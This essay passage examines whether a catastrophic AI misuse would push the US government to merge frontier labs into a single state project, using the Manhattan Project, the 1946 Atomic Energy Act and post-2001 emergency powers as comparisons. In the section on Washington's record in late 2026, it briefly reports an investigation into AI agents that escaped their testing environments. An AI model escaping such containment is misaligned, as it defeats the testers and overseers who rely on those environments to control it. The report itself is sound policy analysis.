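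Much of that money went into building laboratories. Staff at high-containment laboratories, which are those at biosafety levels 3 and 4, work with germs that can kill people who breathe them in, and level 4 is for the most dangerous. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of level 4 laboratories had grown from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. By 2008 there were 1,362 registered level 3 laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*, and no single agency was responsible for safety in all of them.

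It is less clear how much of this growth the letters caused. In 2009 GAO traced the recent expansion to the need for drugs and vaccines after the attacks. But GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) dates the start of the expansion to the 1990s and describes the letters as speeding it up. It also reports that nobody had assessed how many laboratories the country needed.

After the deadly anthrax attacks, the government paid for more laboratories to work with dangerous pathogens, spread among universities, states, companies and its own agencies. A policy like the single AI project would have shut most of these laboratories and moved the work to one or two guarded sites. There was a good argument for doing so, since more laboratories meant more people who could become the next attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* warned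 that the laboratories could supply materials or training for an attack, and GAO noted that the accusation against Ivins raised new concern about insiders. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government employee at a secure government laboratory, which weakens the argument that a state project would prevent misuse.

The comparison with biology is weak on cost. A university can afford to run a biosafety level 3 laboratory, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Spreading the money around would therefore be much harder in AI than it was in biology.

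### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

The best-known explanation of what crises do to governments is the ratchet effect, which the American economic historian Robert Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs argued that the state grows suddenly in a war or a depression and shrinks afterward, but does not return to the path it was on before.

Governments also grow in quiet times, so the lasting effect of a crisis has to be measured against the growth expected without it. Suppose an index of state power stands at 100 and normally rises by 2% a year. A crisis pushes it to 150, and five years after the crisis began it has fallen to 115. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the crisis has left a lasting addition of about five points. If the index had fallen to 108, the state would be more powerful than before the crisis, but there would be no ratchet because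 the index would be below the 110 expected without the crisis.

Higgs was more interested in the scope of a government's authority than in its budget. Hiring more soldiers makes a government bigger, but drafting them gives it a new kind of power over its citizens. Higgs argued that governments in a crisis prefer compulsion partly because it hides the cost. Voters can see the wage bill of a volunteer army, but not what conscripts could have earned at home. For AI, this suggests that officials would rather order the labs to work for them than buy them, since a purchase would visibly add hundreds of billions of dollars to the budget.

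The laws of 2001 and 2002 fit the ratchet pattern fairly closely. The TSA and the Department of Homeland Security still exist. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two, including section 215, lapsed in 2020.

*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025), written for the Independent Institute, which favours small government, introduces newer work on the theory. One of the papers is about the rivalry between the United States and China, in which each government's expansion is a crisis for the other. Neither side then has much chance to relax, so the ratchet is stronger. If AI became a contest of this kind, governments might keep all their emergency powers over the labs instead of handing some back, as they normally do.

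The main objection to Higgs is that governments may have grown for reasons other than crises. The economist Tyler Cowen, cited on the economics site Econlib, pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had only a mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Statistical evidence partly supports Higgs. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, examined all wars between 1965 and 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of government regulation but had no consistent effect on the size of government. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied 69 countries from 1975 to 2015 and found that government size and regulation grew more after an economic crisis when the left was in power. Some of the new policies lasted regardless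 of which party governed next.

The ratchet explains why powers last but does little to explain which powers a government will choose. The political scientist Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events is more useful for that question. A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. It gives people who already have a policy a short window in which to present it as a response to the new problem. In *The World Changed Today* (2004), Birkland concluded that the attacks of 11 September opened such a window for ideas that mostly existed already, though there was some real innovation in cockpit security.

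In early 2001, a government commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, proposed a homeland security agency. In the mid-1990s, the Clinton administration had asked Congress to allow wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Congress had refused. Both ideas became law after the attacks.

Birkland later judged this theory too mechanical in a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. A large event may break a deadlock, speed up an existing trend, or change nothing. It also becomes a symbol, which each side interprets to suit its own proposals. After an AI-assisted attack, a senator who wanted a national project would blame the deaths on private recklessness, while a lab might blame Chinese open-weight models. Opponents of any new law would try to delay it, because the opportunity to pass one is brief and its costs become clearer as the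 alarm fades.

### What happens across many countries

One country's response to one attack may not be typical, so researchers have compared many countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. The more terrorist incidents a country had, the more likely its government was to declare a state of emergency, and repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, which Bjørnskov and Voigt attribute to governments' belief that voters dislike them. Countries already under a state of emergency also suffered more attacks. That may mean that emergency powers don't work, but governments may also declare emergencies where they expect more violence.

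It is less certain that constitutions can restrain governments. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world*, matched a global database of terrorist attacks to an index of emergency powers for 48 mostly autocratic states from 1970 to 2014. Governments used emergency powers more often where the constitution made them politically easy to invoke, and repressed people more after attacks where the constitution gave them more discretion. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, a later study of counterterrorism laws, found that attacks drove governments' responses, and that legislation and constitutional limits did not. If the later result is right, rules that Congress writes in advance to limit a takeover of the labs may affect the government's response less than the size of the attack does.

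*Assessing the effect of international terrorism on civil liberties* (Adam and Tsavou, 2024) more directly estimated how civil liberties would have developed in each target country without an international attack, using data from 1972 to 2018 and accounting for trends before the attack. It then compared these estimates with what happened. Democracies restricted civil liberties for between one and eight years after an attack. Surprisingly, autocracies showed more respect for them.

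*Reactions to Terror Attacks* (Sniderman, Petersen and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on public opinion, concludes that the public's reactions are limited in size and duration, and that tolerance returns to its earlier level. Together with the eight years of restrictions, this suggests that governments adopt emergency powers while people are frightened and keep them long after the fear has gone.

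Together these studies support the second step about as well as anyone could expect. Attacks lead democracies to extend state power, and some of the added power stays. But the studies measure emergencies, repression, regulation and spending, and none counts how often governments took over companies after an attack. Most of the attacks in such data killed few people, so the studies also provide little evidence about how governments would respond to thousands of deaths.

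### What carries over to AI labs

After a catastrophic misuse of AI, the US government would probably act as quickly as it did after 11 September and again draw on existing ideas. Congress gave investigators sweeping new powers within 45 days of the attacks, and officials who already had some authority over the labs could act even faster, as the order on Fable 5 showed. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, so the government would already have a name for a state project. However, the commission's plan was to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, not to merge them. In late 2026 the ready-made policy closest to a merger would still keep several labs in business.

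The government could also respond as it did with airport screening. If attackers got help from a closed American model, the failure would be in the lab's checks on its own users. A federal agency like the TSA could then decide who may use a model's most dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, with its own staff inside each company. Five labs could keep competing under such an agency, as the airlines did under the TSA.

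Taking over the labs would be very different from taking over airport screening. The TSA could train new screeners in a few weeks and did not need the old ones. At most, thousands of people know how to train a frontier model, and a government that drove them away would have little left to run. Even the screening contractors for a time had the support of the president and a majority of the House, and the labs have rich investors and hundreds of millions of customers who could speak up for them.

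On the other hand, officials would have a stronger motive for a takeover than they had in 2001, when the government wanted nothing from the airlines except that they keep flying. The government would want AI for its own soldiers and spies, and it might also believe the systems were too dangerous for any company to hold. It did not have both reasons to take over the airlines or the phone companies, but it did for nuclear technology, which Congress made a government monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

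## What the Manhattan Project shows about state control of a technology

Nuclear weapons are the clearest American case of a government taking control of a whole technology. The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the model for Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who expect Washington to merge the AI labs. But it is a poor example of a catastrophe leading to a takeover, because no atomic attack preceded it. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law almost a year after Hiroshima, is a closer match, though in 1946 there was no private nuclear industry to take over.

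### Expert reports and fear of Germany

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed interested. Roosevelt set up a committee, which first received $6,000 for research. The work stayed small until the summer of 1941, when a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, took the findings to him in October. On 6 December Bush's team met in Washington to launch an all-out research effort, and ten days later senior officials agreed that the army should build the factories. Roosevelt approved the construction plan in June 1942.

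Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the day after Bush's meeting. The project had already begun, because a few experts had persuaded the president that a weapon was feasible and that an enemy might get it first. The attack surely sped it up. It brought the United States into the war, and within two weeks Congress freed the president from the usual rules on defence contracts. The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence that a state AI project could arise without an attack than that an attack would cause one.

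The fear of a German bomb that drove the Manhattan Project was mistaken. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved the American one, because German advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed, though in July 1945 seventy of the scientists signed a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. A government that merged the AI labs because it feared a Chinese breakthrough might find it just as hard to stop if that fear proved mistaken.

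### Army command, university laboratories and company factories

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command of the project in September 1942. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's team designed the bombs, and scientists at the University of Chicago built the first reactor. The government owned the factories and covered the costs of the private companies that ran them. DuPont made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and took a fee of one dollar because it did not want to look like a war profiteer. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated the rare form of uranium used in bombs.

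The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. In its most expensive year it took up roughly 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $120 billion, less than half of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. More than four fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fuel, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed the bomb.

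The government did not take over the companies that worked on the Manhattan Project. DuPont stayed private, and in 1946 it handed the operation of Hanford to General Electric and returned to its ordinary business. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, needed DuPont's engineers and managers but not its commercial products, such as nylon. An AI project would need the labs' main product, and a lab that gave its best model to the state would have little left to sell.

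The project was also less unified than people tend to remember. Groves paid for several ways of making bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work, and the navy had developed one of them separately. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos found that its plutonium bomb would not work as planned and reorganized around a different design. A merged AI project could also keep rival teams going, but its director could close any of them, and no outside competitor would continue the abandoned work.

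### The monopoly of 1946

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of the year, and left Congress in no doubt about what the technology could do. That October the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say in atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. In February 1946 Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. Congress then tightened McMahon's bill, renaming its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information". The House passed the bill 265 to 79, and President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

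The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a government monopoly under an Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members. At the start of 1947 the Commission took over the army's factories, laboratories and staff. It owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. The Act also required it to promote private research, but private researchers who needed plutonium had to get it from the Commission.

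Congress also revoked every patent on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and promised "just compensation". In 1953 the government paid about $300,000 for a patent on slowing down neutrons that Enrico Fermi and several colleagues had taken out in Italy.

The secrecy rules went further than anything Congress had passed before. They covered "Restricted Data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any government document, would in principle hold a state secret. Anyone who shared Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

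The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce a "born secret" rule against the press. In 1979 it won an order stopping a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. A "born secret" rule for AI would run into the problem of information already being public much sooner, because researchers worldwide have already published a great deal about how to train large models.

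The 1946 Act shows that Congress can put a whole field of technology under state control by law, in peacetime, within a year of a terrifying demonstration. This is the best historical support for the third step of the argument, in which the government's control takes the form of one project. But the government already owned nearly everything the Act covered. Members of Congress argued about whether generals or civilians should be in charge, and hardly any wanted to leave bombs to private companies. The parallel with AI would be much closer if five companies had been selling atomic energy to the public in 1945 and each had known how to make a bomb.

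The American government dropped the bomb on Hiroshima itself, so the bombing did not discredit any company. But after a catastrophic misuse of AI, voters might blame a lab, which would make a state takeover more popular than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 needed to be.

### How long one project lasted

The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. It had only one laboratory designing nuclear weapons for about nine years, and the state kept private companies from owning power reactors for eight years.

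The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than two months earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was the middle of 1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so the leak happened under Groves's wartime security, before the stricter 1946 Act. The Act was more effective at shutting out Britain and Canada, which had been partners in the project. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

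Los Alamos lost its monopoly on American nuclear weapons design because the government wanted competition. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly, and the air force was ready to sponsor a laboratory of its own. The Atomic Energy Commission had resisted creating a second weapons laboratory but gave way, and one opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. The University of California managed both laboratories, and they competed for decades to get the military to choose their designs. If a merged AI project began to fall behind a foreign rival, officials might well split it again.

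The rest of the government's monopoly ended because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to show the world a peaceful use of the atom. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under a system of licences, construction permits, hearings and court review. The government kept ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium until 1964, and companies had to use them on its terms. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. By the 1960s critics were complaining that the commission's safety rules were too weak, and in 1975 the government abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

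Nuclear weapons remain a state monopoly, partly because nobody else has a lawful use for them. Civilian reactors did not stay one, even though they share much of the same physics. Governments could split AI in the same way, but the line would be harder to draw because one model can both write marketing copy and break into a company's network.

### The comparison with AI, item by item

| | Atomic energy, 1942–46 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
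|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge | University physicists | Staff of a few competing companies |
| Private money at stake | Almost none | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Commercial use | None to speak of | Hundreds of millions of customers |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own scarce fuel | Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model |
| Visibility | Huge factories, and fallout from tests | Large data centres, but copied weights are easy to hide |

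The private money invested in AI is the biggest obstacle to a merger. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that it was already too late for governments to monopolize AI, because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment were all in private hands. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze sees the AI race as driven by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A president who seized the labs would put a large part of the country's savings at risk. But an attack might first drive down the labs' share prices, as the attacks of September 2001 did to the airlines, and buying the labs would then be much cheaper.

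How easily a technology can be copied matters more for preventing misuse. Even with Klaus Fuchs's help, the Soviets needed four years to make a bomb, because they had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the equivalent work, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

Governments can detect AI development more easily than AI use. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that are visible in satellite photographs and draw as much power as a city. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips and far less power. In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test days after it took place, but Washington would have no similar way to detect a terrorist group running a stolen model.

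Most technologies that armies depend on were not developed through a Manhattan Project. Steel, electricity, jet engines and computers are all essential to modern war, and the American government mostly buys them from private companies. It keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, without taking over the supply chain. Whether AI would follow this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. If officials must add secret data and months of engineering, they can guard those and leave the labs private. If a model can break into hardened networks without that work, as recent tests with the safeguards off suggest, they will want to guard the model itself.

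The nuclear scholar Rebecca Gibbons thinks that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is misdirecting AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that this comparison has prevailed over dozens of alternatives, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. One difference she stresses is how the harm happens. A president can kill millions of people within an hour by ordering a nuclear launch, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model causes harm only indirectly, when other people later use it maliciously. Nothing in nuclear history resembles publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

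Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and a few chief executives can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. This worry doesn't support a single project, because a merger would take these decisions away from several executives but might give them all to one official.

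The strongest argument for comparing AI to the atomic bomb concerns hardware. By 1945 scientists in several countries understood the basic physics of the bomb, and the hard part was making the fuel. Today many researchers understand roughly how to train a frontier model, but few organizations have enough chips to do it, and very few companies can make those chips. A government that controlled the chips and the biggest data centres could decide who trained the most capable models, even if it could not keep the science secret. It might also want the technology for itself and fear it in other hands, as the US government did in 1946.

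The amount of computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods, which weakens this case. A bomb always needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of enriched uranium, however good its design. So a monopoly on large data centres could keep the government's models ahead of everyone else's, but it would not stop smaller developers from reaching today's dangerous abilities a year or two later. The nuclear comparison therefore gives more support to a state project meant to win a race than to one meant to keep weapons away from terrorists.

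### Two plans that borrow the name

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. The program's aim would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority rating for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before any others.

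The DX rating most resembles the original project, since Groves had a similar wartime priority called AAA. The plan would centralize money and the allocation of scarce equipment but leave the labs' ownership, research and staff where they are. It includes no secrecy regime like that of 1946. Anna Tong of Reuters reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed partnerships with business and gave no specific investment strategy. The Commission made its recommendation because of competition with China, not to prevent or answer an attack.

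A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI for scientific research. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the same comparison, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's press release of the same day instead named the Apollo Program as the inspiration. Apollo is probably the better comparison, because it too was a publicly announced civilian programme that relied on many private contractors.

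The Genesis Mission centralizes resources the government already has. The executive order that created it told the energy secretary to put the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools on one secure platform, and to look for robotic laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI. It also told the secretary to choose at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and to vet the platform's users. Companies take part through cooperative agreements, and the order requires clear rules on who owns any inventions. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which still compete with one another.

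The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, as Clare Zhang (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, and its money is spread widely. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. By October, the Department of Energy had raised the number of projects to 297. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.016% of GDP, roughly one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Secrecy is not the rule either, since the department's page for the mission lists an initiative for open models, announced in August 2026, and more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

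Even so, the Genesis Mission could make a later merger easier. The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, so it already has guarded sites, staff with security clearances and decades of experience running secret research through contractors. It now also works with most of the leading AI labs. After an attack, officials could house a single AI project in the department. They would still need new powers, because the Genesis order does not let the department force a lab to join.

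## Why a government might merge the labs, and what it might do instead

The third step of the argument is about the form government control would take. After an AI-assisted attack, officials could license the labs, post inspectors inside them or restrict who may use their models. Anyone who forecasts a merger has to explain why officials would choose one over these measures. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest attempt in *The Project*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. *The Project* predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

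### Aschenbrenner's case for one project

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects it to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He then gives four reasons why private companies should not build it on their own.

Aschenbrenner worries first about the chain of command. He argues that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and would not even need the staff's help, since AI would by then do most of their work. Elected governments already command armed forces strong enough to seize power, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for hundreds of years. He says the labs' own arrangements for restraining their leaders failed the first time they were tested, probably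 referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

This argument supports putting elected officials in charge of the labs, but they could be in charge of several separate labs. The air force buys aircraft from competing manufacturers without giving any of them command over it. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

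Security against theft gives a merger more support. Aschenbrenner expected China to make stealing the best models a top priority for its spies, and he doubted that any private company could stop them. The government could vet and monitor researchers, make them work in sealed rooms, limit their freedom to leave and guard the data centres. It could do all this at five labs, but one is easier to protect. If, for illustration, five labs each had an independent 5% chance of losing their best model in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single lab equally well guarded. In practice the gap would be smaller, because spies would concentrate on one lab instead of dividing their efforts among five. A single project can also be infiltrated, as Los Alamos was by the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs despite wartime secrecy.

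Aschenbrenner argues that competition keeps labs from slowing down for safety. He imagines a year in which AI improves so fast that the situation changes every week. Tests of whether people can trust a new system give ambiguous results, and someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months despite intelligence reports that China is racing ahead. A lab that waited would lose ground to its American competitors, a problem a single project wouldn't have. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions, but admits he isn't confident a government project would make them well.

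His remaining reason is the race with China and other authoritarian states. One project could pool the best scientists and all the available chips. It could then use its lead to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from building superintelligent weapons of their own.

The strongest reasons for a government to run one project instead of controlling several labs are safety and the AI race. Both reasons would be just as strong if no terrorist ever used AI. An attack would mostly make officials more receptive to them.

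In Aschenbrenner's scenario, too, the merger could happen without an attack. He expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a consensus gradually as the models improve. Along the way, he expects the first terrifying demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. These could happen in a laboratory without hurting anyone. He also thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs would be a major part of the trigger. The labs would then merge more or less "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

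His model for how fast this could happen is the spring of 2020, when the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks, and Congress spent more than 10% of GDP. That episode shows Washington can move quickly. But the government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid several competing companies and left them all private, so the comparison supports a fast and expensive response better than it supports a merger.

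### What Washington had done by December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected Washington's mood to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and events have partly borne this out. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, and reports emerged in early June that the National Security Agency was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. That month, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Review suggests that officials may have had secret evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos's abilities, but doubts that this was the main reason for the restriction.

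The formal measures are much weaker than the political mood would suggest. The White House withdrew its order on frontier models in late May, then issued a slightly different version in June that rejects licensing. In September it produced a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timetable. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. On 29 September Trump signed another order, which told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

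The Super Intelligence Force followed in early October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations. The Force has no budget and no legal authority, so it can't order a lab to do anything.

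Ferguson's place on it may still matter. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and it would normally be expected to challenge a merger of the leading labs. Stan reports that Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests models, over AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. If a president wanted to press the labs into a joint project, some of the necessary officials would already be working together.

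The Cairo Review expects the government to go through three stages before it seriously considers seizing a lab, unless a crisis intervenes. Officials would first try to see what the labs are doing, then to control access to the most dangerous models, and then to bring the labs into secret government work. The United States has only partly reached the first stage, with isolated cases of the other two. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the country has no comprehensive federal system for requiring model weight security, pre-release reviews or incident reports, or for stopping a deployment.

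Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, described current policy as mostly "acceleration", one of seven strategies in a paper from the research organization RAND. Under that strategy, the government relies on markets and competition to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants the government to spend more on precautions, but the label fits the June order well.

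None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, who gave the project until 2028 to begin. He also predicted that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was with uranium research before 1941, so a lack of preparation in 2026 is only weak evidence against him. But for his forecast to come true, Washington would now have to move from voluntary testing to a merger in about two years.

### Dangerous technology in many hands

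Aschenbrenner's essay is mostly about rivalry between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for central control bears more directly on misuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning the inventions did good or had mixed effects. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, without scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. Some people would have done it, and cities would not have survived.

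The danger depends on three features of the present world. States can't watch everyone closely enough to stop a determined person in time, no authority can enforce rules on all states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would choose mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers halting the technology or changing people's motives, and finds both hard to rely on. A vulnerable world would therefore need far stronger policing and effective global governance. Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that records what they do, but stresses that this would have its own dangers.

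Some simple arithmetic explains why the number of people matters so much. If N people have access to a technology and each has a probability p of using it for mass murder in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, an attack is almost certain every year with ten million users, but the chance falls to about 1% with ten thousand. These figures are also invented, and p would vary enormously between people, so vetting users would help even more than reducing their number.

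However, N counts users, not developers. If the government merged five labs and the new project kept selling its model to the public, N would stay about the same. Bostrom's argument is a reason to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, whether one lab has them or five. It is also a reason to monitor how people use the technology, which the government could do without merging the labs.

### Why a merger is an indirect answer to misuse

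An attacker can get hold of a capable model in three main ways, and each has a remedy that doesn't involve merging anyone.

| How attackers get the model | What a merger would change | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They use it through an ordinary account | Little, if the project still sells access | Identity checks, monitoring, and limits on the most dangerous abilities |
| They steal the weights | It leaves fewer places to guard, but a bigger prize in the one that remains | Compulsory security standards at every lab |
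| They download open weights | It could stop new American releases but would not recall old copies | Tests before developers publish weights, and better defences |

A merger could help with the first row of the table. When several companies compete, a user banned by one can go to another, and a company may loosen its safeguards because customers dislike refusals. A single project would have one set of rules and no competitor with looser ones. It could also withhold its best model from the public. But a regulator could impose the same rules on every lab, make them share lists of banned users, and order them to withhold a model, much as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

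Withholding everything would also cut off the labs' customers, and Aschenbrenner doesn't propose it. He expects private companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the initial danger has passed, and older models to remain open while the project is running. If those older models can already help someone make a virus or break into a hospital's network, his project would leave much of the misuse problem unsolved.

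Some critics of a state project think it would reduce misuse. Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four possible futures for AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They rated the risk of misuse as low under an American national project and high if the government kept its present light-touch approach. They oppose the project because they rate the risks of war, lost control over AI and lasting tyranny under it as high.

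Their low rating for misuse probably depends on more than merging the American labs. In their version of the project, the United States races ahead and then establishes control over AI development worldwide, which would let it stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. The merger alone would not give it that power.

### Review, pause, defence and limits on open weights

Compulsory review before release is the remedy closest to what the government already does. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the June order, proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model. The blueprint also proposes yearly audits, protection of weights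 against theft, and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

Anthropic's draft bill seems to give regulators more power, making their reviews much more than advice. Ackerman, who cites the bill as proof of the company's callousness, says it would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Review catches only the flaws that testers find. The suspected flaw in Fable 5's safeguards emerged only after release, so a review would have to continue for as long as the model was on sale. Review can also drive customers away. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable American restrictions make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, since Washington cannot switch them off.

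Opponents of state control dislike review for a different reason. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing and compulsory reviews protect established companies, because regulators come to equate the public interest with the interests of the firms they oversee. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares until its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped dismantle it. This criticism applies more strongly to a merger, which would remove competition altogether.

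A ban or a pause would suit people who think no government can manage AI safely. Some Democrats in Congress have proposed banning superintelligence or pausing advanced AI development, and Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means to halt it together, starting with the ability to monitor specialized chips. A halt would stop models from becoming more dangerous but leave existing ones in use. The United States would find it hard to sustain a pause alone because Chinese labs would be left to catch up, and an international pause would need inspections that both China and the United States accepted.

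A frightened public might well prefer a pause to a merger. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would probably push for a merger because they want better models.

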